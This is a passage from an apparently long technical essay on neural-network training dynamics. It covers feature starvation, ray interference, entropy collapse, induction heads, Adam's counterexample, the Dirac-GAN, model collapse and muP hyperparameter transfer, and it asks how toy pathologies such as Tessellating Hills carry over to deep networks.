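Both rates contain the same factor, 1/(1 + eᶻ), which shrinks as the classifier becomes more confident. After 100 units of time, z is about 6.9 and the factor has dropped from 0.5 to about 0.001, so the weak feature has almost stopped learning. It contributes only 0.69 to z, whereas it would have reached about 4.6 if trained alone for the same time.

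If the strong feature is missing from new examples, the classifier gives the correct answer a probability of only 67 per cent, although the weak feature alone could have supported 99 per cent. If the strong feature points to the wrong answer, the classifier gives that answer with high confidence.

Pezeshki and colleagues call a feature starved if a network learns it less when another feature becomes stronger, and they proved that this happens in a simplified model of training. They also tested networks on coloured digits, where colour predicted the label in training but was misleading afterwards, and on celebrity photographs in which hair colour was correlated with gender. Networks with standard training relied too much on the easier feature.

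Their remedy, spectral decoupling, adds a penalty on large outputs, so the network gains less from using one feature to become ever more confident. It improved results in both image tests. The remedy works only when training examples differ in which features they contain, so it would not help in the two-feature example above. Every example there contains the features in the same proportion, and w₁ stays three times w₂ with or without the penalty.

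In starvation, as in Tessellating Hills, an early lead decides the outcome, and the outcome lasts. But the strong feature wins because it lowers the training loss fastest. It doesn't reinforce itself in the linear example, where w₁ grows more and more slowly, though it could in a deeper network, where the layers' weights multiply together. The training loss approaches zero in both cases, so starvation isn't a search pathology, and neither is the reliance on a bright pixel.

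### What if success decides the next data?

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and learns from rewards, so its behaviour determines which data it sees next. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) showed how this can make a system learn one skill at a time even when learning several together would be faster.

Imagine an agent that meets two situations, A and B, equally often and has to press one of two buttons. The left button is correct in A and the right button in B. The agent has one adjustable number for each situation, plus a preference for left or right that applies in both.

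If the agent succeeds in a situation with probability p, the learning signal from that situation is p(1 − p). This is small when p is near zero, because the agent then almost never sees a reward. Each situation's score changes at a rate equal to twice its own signal minus the other's, because the two situations pull the shared preference in opposite directions.

Suppose the agent starts with a success rate of 20 per cent in A and 5 per cent in B. The signals are 0.16 and 0.0475. The score for B changes at a rate of 2 × 0.0475 − 0.16 = −0.065, so B gets worse while A improves. By a hand calculation, success in B falls to about 0.8 per cent, and by then A is above 98 per cent. B doesn't reach 50 per cent until roughly t = 160. Without A, it would have reached 50 per cent at about t = 12.

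The problem depends on both the learning signal and the shared parameters. If somebody told the agent the correct button each time, the signal would be 1 − p, and the agent would learn most from the situations where it fails. The score for B would rise from the start, despite the shared preference. If the situations shared no parameters, the agent would learn B slowly, but learning A would not lower B's score.

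Recovery is slow here for the same reason as for a neglected expert. An option that the system rarely uses gets little reinforcement. For an agent with no shared preference, the probability p of success in one situation follows dp/dt = p²(1 − p)², which is the equation for the neglected expert apart from a constant.

Schaul and colleagues derived their results for simple choice problems of this kind. They suggested possible remedies, including learning from data that the current behaviour didn't produce, but did not offer a complete solution. They also acknowledged that plateaus do not occur everywhere in deep reinforcement learning, and that common training techniques may already prevent some of them.

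In *Unified dynamics of training, learning, inference, and reinforcement in neural networks*, Wang (2026) tested one half of the loop in a small recurrent network that had mastered four skills. When all further practice went to one skill, accuracy on the other three ended about 39 percentage points lower than under balanced practice. The rewards were correct throughout. Returning to balanced practice partway through raised accuracy on the other skills from 70 to 99 per cent. Wang chose how much practice each skill got, so the experiment shows that concentrated data can damage other skills, but not that a network's own successes would concentrate the data.

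### Do language models narrow their own choices?

A related loop appears when developers use reinforcement learning to improve a language model's reasoning. The model writes several answers to a problem, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its choices, often falls sharply early in this training, which researchers call entropy collapse. The model then produces much the same answer each time, so it has less to learn from.

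Even equally good answers can compete in this way. Suppose a model gives one correct answer 60 per cent of the time, another correct answer 30 per cent, and a wrong one 10 per cent, and that both correct answers earn the same reward. If the model's scores for the three answers can change freely, training raises the score of each correct answer in proportion to how often the model already gives it. By a hand calculation, when the wrong answer has fallen to 0.2 per cent, the first correct answer has risen to about 88 per cent and the second has fallen to about 12 per cent.

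Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in several families of language models in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. Without measures to preserve entropy, performance R and entropy H closely followed

R = −a·eᴴ + b,

with constants a and b fitted to each model. The formula implies a ceiling of b − a, which the model reaches when its entropy is zero. They also showed that entropy falls when the choices that are already likely are also the ones that training rewards most. Limiting the updates for the small share of tokens where this link was strongest kept entropy higher and improved the results.

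Training rules can add to the narrowing. A common rule removes the incentive to raise a choice's probability by more than 20 per cent in one round of updates. A choice at 1 per cent can rise to only about 1.2 per cent, while one at 90 per cent is practically unrestricted. In *DAPO* (2025), Yu, Zhang and colleagues raised the limit to 28 per cent, which kept entropy higher and modestly improved accuracy on a mathematics competition test.

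Penalising bad answers can have a similar result, which Ren (2025) calls the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*. Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 60, 30, 9 and 1 per cent, and one large update penalises the last option. If the scores are freely adjustable and the step size is 1, the probabilities become about 68, 25, 6 and 0.2 per cent. The top option gains, while the two middle options lose even though the update didn't penalise them.

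This loop favours whatever is already ahead, and it occurs in large networks. It is less clear whether it harms the objective. Where a problem has a single correct answer, the best possible model has zero entropy, so part of the fall in entropy is learning. The harm comes when the model stops exploring before it has found better answers. The fitted formula suggests that this happens, and the successful interventions are better evidence for it. But the reward still usually rises during the collapse, and the process depends on the model producing its own data, whereas Tessellating Hills has no data and a fixed landscape.

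### What happens when the parts help each other?

Sudden growth inside a network does not have to come from competition. An induction head is a mechanism in a transformer that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. If a text has mentioned "Harry Potter", an induction head helps predict "Potter" the next time "Harry" appears. These heads tend to form abruptly, at about the same time as the loss drops sharply.

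Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied the cause in *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?* by training small transformers on an artificial task. The model saw labelled images and had to label a new one. The examples included an image of the same class, so the model could find the match and copy its label.

Their main method was to fix some of the network's internal activity throughout training, which they compared to optogenetics, a technique neuroscientists use to switch chosen brain cells on and off with light. If one part does its job perfectly from the first step, researchers can see how the other parts learn when that part doesn't delay them. Removing a part from a finished network would show only what the network uses, not what delayed its learning.

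In this way they identified three interacting subcircuits. Roughly, one links each item to the item before it, another finds the match, and the third copies the label. None is much use until the others work, so all three improve slowly at first and then quickly together.

They reproduced the pattern in a small model of several components multiplied together, similar to the layer models above. A hand calculation for the three-layer product from earlier, a·b·c, shows the effect of fixing a component. With all three numbers starting at 0.1, the product took about 9.1 units of time to get halfway to its target of 1. With a fixed at 1, this falls to 2.3, and with both a and b fixed at 1, to 0.6. The last case has no slow start because c's growth no longer depends on a or b growing first.

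This is strong evidence for a feedback loop because the researchers changed the loop's parts inside a trained network instead of relying on the shape of the loss curve. The main limits are that the network was small and the task was artificial. Holding one part fixed also changes the gradients that reach the others, so they learn under conditions that would not occur in normal training.

The subcircuits helped one another, and the loss fell faster as they grew, which is the opposite of a demon's effect. There was also little sign of one induction head dominating. Several formed even though one could have done the task, and their contributions added together.

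### Has anyone found the Tessellating Hills mechanism itself?

None of these studies found a loss landscape whose hills grow in the direction they push and eventually block the descent, but most did not look for one.

In routing collapse, some experts reinforce themselves at the expense of others, but nobody has shown that this blocks training. A model with idle experts keeps learning and ends with less usable capacity. In Tessellating Hills, no resource is used up, and the ball stops even though a way down is still open nearby. A neglected expert is also easy to see in the router's statistics and fairly easy to bring back with a bias. Nobody has reported an equally simple way to detect a growing wall in the loss landscape, so the lack of reported walls is only weak evidence that they don't exist.

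## Why did some toy pathologies carry over and others not?

Nobody knows whether the trap in Tessellating Hills forms in deep networks, but researchers have had years to check three other toy models of training failure. A flaw in the optimiser Adam has mattered much less in practice than its toy example suggested. A two-parameter model of image generators led to a remedy that worked on real ones. The third failure, model collapse, depends largely on whether developers throw away their old data. In each of the three, training provably goes wrong in a system small enough to work through by hand, though none involves growing hills.

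### How Adam can go the wrong way

Adam is the most popular method for training neural networks. It averages recent slopes to choose a direction, and it divides each step by the typical size of recent slopes. For one parameter x with slope g and learning rate α, each step makes these changes:

m → β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v → β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

x → x − α·m/√v

The settings β₁ and β₂, both between 0 and 1, control how long past slopes affect Adam's updates. With a β₂ of 0.999, for example, v averages over roughly the last thousand steps.

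The paper that introduced Adam included a proof that it converges. Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2018), in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, found an error in the proof and constructed a problem on which Adam fails. The problem has one parameter, x, which must stay between −1 and 1. The loss is Cx on every third step and −x on the other two, as if training cycled through three batches of data with conflicting gradients. C is larger than 2, so the three losses add up to a positive value times x, (C − 2)x, and the best value of x is −1. They proved that Adam with β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 1/(1 + C²) ends up at +1, the worst value.

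If C = 3, then β₂ = 0.1. Gradient descent would move x by −3α, +α and +α, for a total of −α, which is in the right direction. Once Adam has settled into a repeating cycle, it moves x as follows.

| Slope | v after the step | Movement of x |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.21 | −1.05α |
| −1 | 1.72 | +0.76α |
| −1 | 1.07 | +0.97α |

The three steps add up to +0.68α, so x drifts the wrong way until it reaches +1. The large slope raises v immediately, which shrinks its own step almost to a third. Most of that increase in v has decayed by the next two steps, so the small slopes produce nearly full-sized steps.

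The failure also occurs with a longer memory. Reddi and colleagues proved that for any settings with β₁ below √β₂, including the usual ones, Adam fails on some problem of this kind. In one test with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99, the slope was 1,010 once every 101 steps and −10 otherwise, and Adam again went to the wrong end.

Their remedy, AMSGrad, divides by the square root of the largest v so far. In the example with C = 3, this maximum stays at 8.21 for all three steps, and the total movement is −0.35α, in the right direction.

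AMSGrad also did better than Adam in its first tests on real data, including a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, but this advantage didn't hold in general. The survey *Optimization for deep learning* (2019) describes AMSGrad's performance as similar to Adam's or slightly worse, although *microAI* (2022), a small engineering application, found it more stable. *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (2021) describes another toy problem, on which AMSGrad settles at a local maximum and Adam with momentum doesn't. AMSGrad's convergence proof also had a flaw, which Tran and Le repaired in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version* (2019).

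### Who chooses first, the problem or the settings?

In *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022) asked why Adam works well at settings for which a counterexample exists. They pointed out that Reddi and colleagues choose β₁ and β₂ first and then construct a problem on which Adam fails to converge with those values, whereas practitioners start with a problem and tune the settings to it.

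The example with C = 3 shows how much it matters whether the problem or the settings are chosen first. By a hand calculation with β₁ = 0, the drift changes direction at a β₂ of about 0.47. At 0.999, x moves in the correct direction, by −0.52α every three steps. Someone could then change the problem to make Adam fail again, but a dataset doesn't change in response to the settings.

Zhang and colleagues proved that if the class of problems is fixed in advance, a large enough β₂ brings Adam close to points where the slope is zero, again provided β₁ is below √β₂. With a small β₂, Adam can diverge to infinity. They also trained networks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 at 2,500 combinations of settings. With a large β₂, almost any β₁ worked. When β₁ and β₂ were both small, the error was about 1.4 times as large, compared with 70 times on a toy function. Poor settings therefore increase the error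 in real networks too, but far less than in the toy function.

A "large enough" β₂ may have to be very close to 1. In the test with a slope of 1,010, a rough calculation suggests that x would drift the wrong way even at a β₂ of 0.999, and that reversing the drift would take 0.9999. In general, the theory requires a higher β₂ when the data is split into more, smaller batches. *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites language model experiments that agree. For a model with 1.2 billion parameters, the best β₂ was 0.999 at a batch size of 64 but 0.95 at 2,048 and above. The toy mechanism could produce this pattern, but so could ordinary sampling noise, which a higher β₂ also smooths out by averaging over more steps.

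*On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026) proves that Adam fails on slopes of 2 + δ, −1 and −1 for every choice of β₁ and β₂, as long as δ is positive and small enough. AdamW and Muon fail on the same example.

However, the harm is limited because δ has to be "small enough". At β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, the settings they list for GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3, their formulas imply that δ must be below about 0.003. The three slopes then cancel almost exactly, so although Adam goes to the worst value of x, the average loss there is only about 0.002 higher than at the best value.

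The original warning was still useful. Reddi and colleagues were responding to reports of poor convergence on real tasks, where a few batches gave large, informative slopes whose influence on Adam's updates soon faded. The toy model showed how that could happen and gave a reason to use a large β₂. It did not establish that people should stop using Adam, and Heilman and Mohanty report that Adam still appears to be more widely used than AMSGrad.

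### Two parameters that chase each other

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other. The generator produces fake images, and the discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. This training is often unstable.

*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) reduced the problem to two numbers, θ and ψ, in a model called the Dirac-GAN. All the real data sit at 0, and the generator always produces the number θ. The discriminator gives each number x a score of ψx, where a higher score means "more likely to be fake". The generator is trained to lower the score of its output, and the discriminator is trained to raise it. The ideal outcome is θ = ψ = 0, where the fake data match the real data and the discriminator can't tell them apart.

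Close to that point, with the usual GAN loss and very small steps, the two numbers follow

dθ/dt = −ψ/2,

dψ/dt = θ/2.

The squared distance from the ideal point is θ² + ψ². Its rate of change is

2θ·(−ψ/2) + 2ψ·(θ/2) = 0,

so the distance never changes and the two numbers go round in a circle. While θ is positive, the discriminator's slope keeps increasing, which pushes θ down. When θ reaches 0, the generator is producing perfect data, but the slope is at its steepest and pushes θ out the other side.

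Steps of finite size make this worse. If both numbers update at the same time, each step multiplies the distance by √(1 + h²/4), where h is the learning rate. At h = 0.1, the distance doubles in about 555 steps. If the numbers update alternately, they keep circling.

When the generator gets everything right, nothing pushes the discriminator to flatten its slope. A gradient penalty adds that push by penalizing steep slopes. In the toy, this adds −γψ to dψ/dt, where γ is the strength of the penalty. The squared distance then changes at the rate −2γψ², which is negative except at moments when ψ is 0, so the circle becomes an inward spiral. With γ = 0.2, the distance halves roughly every 7 units of time. At γ = 1, the circling disappears. A much stronger penalty slows convergence again, because the discriminator's slope is then too small to move the generator quickly. At γ = 10, halving takes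 about 28 units.

Mescheder and colleagues then proved that under certain assumptions, similar penalties make full-sized GANs converge if they start close enough to a solution. In tests on real images, the penalty stabilized training on CIFAR-10. Without the penalty, a single GAN trained on all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, soon produced only a few kinds of image, a failure called mode collapse. The penalty prevented this. It also worked for faces at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels.

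This is a good record for a model with two parameters, probably mainly because its central assumption is roughly true of images. Earlier theory had shown that GAN training converges near a solution when the data spread over the whole input space. But real images occupy only a thin part of that space, since almost any random set of pixels looks like static. The model's single data point is an extreme case of such a thin set.

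The toy also made a wrong prediction about WGAN-GP, a popular method whose penalty pushes the discriminator's slope towards a fixed size instead of zero. WGAN-GP doesn't converge on the Dirac-GAN but works well in practice. Mescheder and colleagues suggest that training may circle the solution closely enough that the images still look good. Alternatively, real discriminators may have solutions that the toy leaves out. If the discriminator can also use x², the toy has stable solutions without any penalty.

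The penalty on steep slopes could have helped the image generators for some reason other than stopping circling. On ImageNet it prevented mode collapse, which can't happen in the Dirac-GAN because that model produces only one number.

### Why does a bell curve shrink when it copies itself?

In model collapse, a model produces text or images that become training data for the next model, and errors build up from one generation to the next.

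The simplest version starts with a bell curve. We draw M numbers from it, estimate their mean and variance, use the estimates to define a new bell curve, and repeat. The variance tends to shrink over the generations, even though the standard estimate of the variance is unbiased, so the average variance stays the same from one generation to the next.

But the random errors multiply. Suppose each generation is equally likely to multiply the variance by 0.5 or 1.5. The average factor is 1, but one decrease and one increase together multiply the variance by 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. Over many generations, nearly every run shrinks towards zero, while a few grow enough to keep the average constant. For the bell curve with M samples per generation, the typical variance after n generations is about e^(−n/M) times its starting value. It halves in about 70 generations with 100 samples per generation, and in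 about 7,000 with 10,000 samples.

At the scale of real training data, this shrinkage would be extremely slow. Rare items are lost more easily. If an item makes up one part in M of the data, a sample of size M misses it about 37 per cent of the time, however large M is. In a simple model that only reproduces items from its training sample, a missed item can never return.

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved that the bell curve's variance goes to zero and that its expected distance from the original grows without limit. They also fine-tuned a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a replacement dataset of the same size, fine-tuned the next model on that, and repeated the process. Perplexity on real text rose from about 20 to 28. When they kept a random 10 per cent of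 the original data in each generation, the models degraded only slightly.

Unlike the bell curve toy, the language experiment generated its data with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations instead of drawing them at random. This favours common phrasing and would narrow the data even if every model were perfect. So the toy's sampling errors may not be the main cause of the rise in perplexity.

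### Replacing data or adding to it

In the bell curve model, each generation's data replace all earlier data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) asked in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* what happens if new data are added to the old data instead.

They used another toy model, a sequence of linear models, each trained on noisy outputs of its predecessors. If new data replace old, every generation adds the same amount of squared error, so the total grows in proportion to the number of generations. If data accumulate, the newest batch is 1/i of the dataset at generation i, so its noise shifts the model by 1/i as much and adds 1/i² as much squared error. The total is then the first generation's error multiplied by 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, a sum that never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

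The table gives the error relative to the first model, which learns only from real data. In the middle column, the dataset grows just as fast but contains only output from the latest model.

| Generation | Replace | Grow, latest output only | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

More data therefore slows the growth of the error, but keeping the earlier data stops it. The bell curve behaves similarly. By a hand calculation with 100 samples per generation, accumulating data would reduce the typical variance by only about 1 per cent in total, however many generations follow.

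Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same contrast in language models with 9 to 125 million parameters, trained from scratch on simple children's stories. The loss rose with each generation when new data replaced earlier data, but stayed level or fell when data accumulated. Diffusion models that generated molecular structures gave similar results. Image models trained on faces were the exception. Their error still rose slowly when data accumulated, and they stopped producing details such as glasses. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had generated the children's stories, so even the "real" data in the language-model experiment were synthetic.

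### What counts as collapse?

Part of the later dispute is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, examined 28 papers and found eight definitions, including any rise in error, unlimited growth in error, loss of variety and loss of rare data. In one case, an image generator's error doubled over five generations and then levelled off. One group of researchers called this collapse, while another cited the same chart as evidence that collapse had been avoided.

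Schaeffer and colleagues also showed that the two halves of the bell curve result have different causes. The variance shrinks, while the expected distance from the original grows because the mean drifts. That distance is an average over many runs, and it keeps growing because of a few increasingly rare ones. In almost every run, the mean stops moving once the variance is nearly zero, typically about one original standard deviation from where it began. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that a definition of model collapse should describe what happens in a single run, since developers can't afford to average over many.

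Whether accumulation prevents collapse can depend on how collapse is defined. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if its error is much higher than it would be with the same amount of natural data. In the linear toy model, ten batches of real data would reduce the error to about a tenth of its value after the first batch, whereas one real batch followed by nine synthetic ones raises it to 1.55 times that value. Accumulation keeps the error from growing without bound, but the model has still collapsed by this definition, because the synthetic batches took the place of real data without adding new information.

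Schaeffer, who also worked on the accumulation study, and colleagues argue that the catastrophic predictions rest on unrealistic conditions. Developers don't delete their data after each model. Meta trained Llama 1 on up to 1.4 trillion tokens, Llama 2 on 2 trillion and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. These figures don't show how much of the growth was synthetic. Schaeffer and colleagues still regard the loss of rare data as a real threat.

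Work from 2026 supports a conditional answer. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that replacing data and accumulating it can lead to sharply different results, but that even accumulation avoids collapse only under certain mathematical conditions. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), a model whose training data were only 10 per cent fresh in each round kept drifting further from the true distribution. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1 per cent synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. This doesn't contradict the results on accumulation, because failing to improve is different from getting steadily worse.

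*Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* uses another toy model and makes the opposite prediction, that when generations of learners train on each other's output, the data can settle into a stable, structured form. According to its discussion, the theory still needs to be extended to nonlinear networks and more realistic data.

### Did the assumption hold?

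Each toy pathology depends on one main assumption, and whether it carried over to deep network training depended largely on how realistic that assumption was.

| Toy | Assumption behind the failure | Does it hold in practice? | What carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam's counterexample | Someone fits the problem to Adam's settings | Rarely, since people tune the settings to the problem | A reason to use a long memory |
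| Dirac-GAN | The data fill only a thin part of the space, and nothing flattens the discriminator | Roughly, for images without a penalty | The instability and a remedy |
| Self-copying bell curve | New data replace all the old data | Not in the usual training of large models | The risk to rare data |

The size of a toy model doesn't explain the difference. The Dirac-GAN has only two parameters, yet it was the most useful of the three and helped to stabilise vastly larger networks. This weakens the objection that Tessellating Hills can't be informative because it has only 17 parameters. The more serious objection is the lack of evidence for growing hills in real networks.

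A toy model's realism is a matter of degree and depends on the training setup. Repeatedly fine-tuning a model on only its own output replaces data, regardless of what developers of large models do. Training with very small batches and a short memory of past gradients is closer to Adam's counterexample than most training is.

We can't infer from these three cases how often toy failures carry over. They were chosen because their later history is well documented, which excludes toys that nobody followed up. The success rate also depends on how success is defined, since all three toys showed a real mechanism but only the Dirac-GAN led to a remedy that clearly worked on large networks. Even if the three were a random sample, one success would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 to 91 per cent.

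## What evidence would justify applying a toy result to deep networks?

Applying a toy model's result to deep networks requires checking more than whether its main assumption holds in practice. The table lists six tests and the kind of claim each supports.

| Test | What passing it supports |
|---|---|
| The driving assumption follows from the architecture, data or optimiser | Possibility in real networks |
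| Researchers can measure the toy's variables in a real network | Prevalence, once they count cases in ordinary runs |
| The toy predicts numbers that nobody used to fit it | Magnitude, and to some extent mechanism |
| Breaking the loop in a real network removes the effect | Mechanism, and magnitude from the change in loss |
| The effect persists as networks grow | Prevalence and magnitude in large networks |
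| Simpler explanations, such as an ordinary local minimum or chance, don't fit | Mechanism |

A toy model doesn't have to pass all six. Claiming that a failure can happen in networks requires much less evidence than claiming that it spoils one run in ten.

### Assumptions and measurements

Simon and colleagues accept temporary assumptions about a network's weights or behaviour if researchers eventually explain them from first principles. Nobody has explained the growing hills in Tessellating Hills this way. The multiplication of layers remains the most promising source of an explanation.

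Measurement is often the practical obstacle. Sharpness, for example, takes a lot of computation to measure in a large language model, and most studies of it have used networks of about 10 million parameters. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) propose a substitute that takes less computation. They try different step lengths in the direction of the next training update and find the smallest learning rate at which the step would raise the loss. They divide 2 by that rate to get what they call the critical sharpness. The whole measurement usually takes five or six evaluations of the loss.

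Critical sharpness, measured on saved checkpoints of OLMo-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, fell early in training, then rose through the rest of pretraining and a later stage on more specialised data. The learning rate was falling for most of that rise, which raises the stability threshold, so sharpness would be expected to rise if training stayed at the edge of stability. These measurements don't show what holds the sharpness near the threshold.

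A substitute can also differ from the variable in the toy. For plain gradient descent, critical sharpness is roughly an average of the curvatures in all directions, weighted by how strongly the gradient points in each. If the gradient points equally in two directions with curvatures of 100 and 1, the average is 50.5, but the sharpness, which is the largest curvature, is 100. In a small image classifier trained on full batches, critical sharpness stayed almost level while the true sharpness climbed, then jumped to the threshold. A researcher who measured only critical sharpness would have dated the rise too late.

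Tessellating Hills is harder to apply to deep networks because researchers don't know which features of a network's loss correspond to a splotch in the toy model, though they can easily record how far the network's weights have moved.

### Do small-model results survive an increase in size?

The best-studied case is the learning rate. Developers want to tune it on a small model and reuse it on a large one, and a toy calculation suggests a way to do this.

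Suppose we add n independent random numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and multiply the total by c. We want the result to have a typical size of 1. The best c is 1/√n, which is 0.1 for a hundred numbers and 0.01 for ten thousand. If we tune c on a hundred numbers and reuse it on ten thousand, the result is ten times too large. But if we write c as α/√n and tune α instead, the best α is 1 at both sizes.

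*Tensor Programs V* (2022) applies this idea to networks through the maximal update parameterisation (μP), a set of rules for how each layer's starting weights and learning rate should change with its width, the number of units in the layer. A linear network with one input, one output and n hidden units shows the reason for these rules. Its output is x·(u₁v₁ + … + uₙvₙ). One step of gradient descent adds a multiple of uᵢ to each vᵢ, which changes the output by a multiple of u₁² + … + uₙ². With the usual starting weights, that sum is about n, so the same learning rate changes the output a hundred times as much in a network a hundred times as wide. μP starts the v weights smaller, divides their learning rate by n, and multiplies the learning rate of the u weights by n. By a hand calculation, the output then changes by about the same amount at every width.

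In a small image classifier under the usual rules, the best learning rate changed by roughly a factor of ten between widths of 256 and 8,192. Under μP, the best rate at width 128 was also the best at 8,192. *Tensor Programs V* also reports tuning a language model with 40 million parameters and reusing the settings on one with 6.7 billion. The large model beat the published results of a GPT-3 model of the same size, and tuning took only 7 per cent as much compute as pretraining. The comparison across widths is the better evidence, because the GPT-3 model's settings may have been poor.

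Such transfer isn't guaranteed. Near the best learning rate the loss is nearly flat, so an error of size b in the rate raises the loss by only about b². *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (Ghosh, Wu and Bietti, 2025) uses this to work out when tuning a small model saves computation. If the remaining loss gap shrinks with width n as n^(−α) and the error in the best setting shrinks as n^(−β), transfer beats tuning the large model directly only when β is greater than α/2.

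A learning rate tuned on a small network only sometimes works for a wider one. In small language models trained with Adam, the rate tuned at width 128 was nearly the best at width 2,048. With Muon, the reused rate performed worse than the best rate at larger widths. In a two-layer network on an artificial task, the rate that was best at widths up to 8,192 was clearly wrong for wider networks, even under μP, a parametrization designed to keep the best rate stable as width grows. A pattern that holds at several sizes can therefore fail at larger ones.

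Research on optimisers shows how hard it can be to tell whether an effect has faded. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives on language models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Several of the alternatives had a reputation for training twice as fast as AdamW. The researchers measured speed by how much more data AdamW needed to reach the same loss.

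Alternatives to AdamW gained part of their reputation for speed from comparisons with poorly tuned AdamW. Tuning only the learning rate in a common AdamW recipe made a model of about 100 million parameters train up to twice as fast. Against a well-tuned AdamW, the best alternatives were about 1.4 times as fast on the smallest models but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. An extrapolation suggested that Muon, one of these alternatives, would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

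Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, suspected that poorly scaled settings made these optimisers lose their advantage over AdamW in larger models. When they scaled learning rates by μP and made weight decay inversely proportional to width, Muon and two related optimisers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When they kept the settings constant, the advantage quickly disappeared. Even with a scaling rule that suits AdamW, Muon was less than 1.1 times as fast as AdamW at the largest size.

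Small tuning errors matter this much because a language model's loss falls very slowly with extra computation. Qiu and colleagues calculate that a 2 per cent difference in loss can look like a 40 per cent difference in the computation needed.

This explanation is plausible but not conclusive. Wen and colleagues tuned each optimiser directly up to about 500 million parameters, and the speed advantage had already fallen to about 1.3 times within that range. They extrapolated the settings for larger models, and checked the extrapolation with a full search only for AdamW. The two studies also used different data and batch sizes, and neither went beyond 1.4 billion parameters. Developers have used Muon to train models with a trillion parameters, which shows that it works at that size but not that it is faster than AdamW there.

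The rerun of Tessellating Hills with 1,000 side coordinates has the same ambiguity, since the extra coordinates also made the hills steeper. To test whether a trap persists at larger sizes, researchers need a rule for adjusting the settings at each size and a check that the rule works. Otherwise, a trap could seem to appear or vanish just because the settings got worse.

### A correct prediction with the wrong cause

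μP also shows why successful predictions aren't enough to establish a mechanism. Its rules assume that an update of a given size relative to the weights changes a layer's output more in a wider layer, by a factor proportional to the square root of the width. It therefore makes relative updates smaller in wide networks. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, measured this in language models and found that the assumption held only briefly at the start of training. After that, updates of the same relative size had about the same effect at different widths.

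Learning rates nevertheless transferred well when weight decay increased in proportion to width. With AdamW, the relative size of the updates eventually depends on the learning rate multiplied by the weight decay. When the width doubles, μP halves the learning rate, so doubling the weight decay keeps the product constant and cancels the effect of μP's reduction later in training. When Kosson and colleagues left the weight decay unchanged, relative updates stayed smaller in the wider network, as μP prescribes, and the learning rate transferred poorly.

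So for most of training, weight decay produced the effect that people had credited to μP. *Tensor Programs V* had listed weight decay among the settings that its method does not transfer. In the new account, μP helps mainly by keeping early updates small, and a slower learning-rate warmup could largely replace it.

A developer who only wants a good learning rate may not need to know which explanation is right, but a claim about mechanism depends on it. Testing such a claim requires changing the suspected cause and observing the effect, as in the experiments that held parts of a transformer fixed while its induction heads formed. Nobody appears to have run a similar test of the mechanism in Tessellating Hills.

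### An experiment for the Hills mechanism

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) provide the closest precedent in *The Butterfly Effect*. They trained a network up to some point, made two copies, changed one slightly, and trained both on identical batches in the same order, so any later difference had to come from that change.

At the start of training, changing a single weight in one copy of an image classifier was enough to send the copies to different solutions, with a region of higher loss on the straight line between them. Small changes had much less effect after only 0.5 per cent of training. Halfway through, only very large changes, about a tenth of the size of the starting weights, still led to separate solutions. The distance between the copies didn't grow exponentially.

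Kwok and colleagues learned where training goes but not whether it gets stuck, because they trained their networks long enough to perform about equally well. A search for the Hills mechanism could extend their method.

1. Save a checkpoint and train 40 copies from it, each with its own random order of batches. At each moment, average the weights of all 40. A copy's displacement is its difference from that average.
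2. In 20 of the copies, look for directions in which a larger displacement early on predicts further movement the same way later.
3. Check those directions in the other 20 copies.
4. Start new copies from the checkpoint, moved by chosen distances along one of the confirmed directions, and train them on identical batches. Measure how fast each moves further in that direction.
5. Fit the growth law to these measurements, and use it to predict later movement.
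6. Remove the displacement partway through some runs and compare their final losses with those of runs that keep it.

Steps 2 and 3 guard against chance. With 100 candidate directions and a 5 per cent threshold, about five would pass even if displacement had no effect. Momentum can also keep a copy moving in the same direction for a while, so the early and late measurements should be far enough apart for that effect to fade.

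The push in step 4 has to be an average over many training steps. The slope at a single point would be misleading, because the feedback in Tessellating Hills comes from the small drift left over after many ridges.

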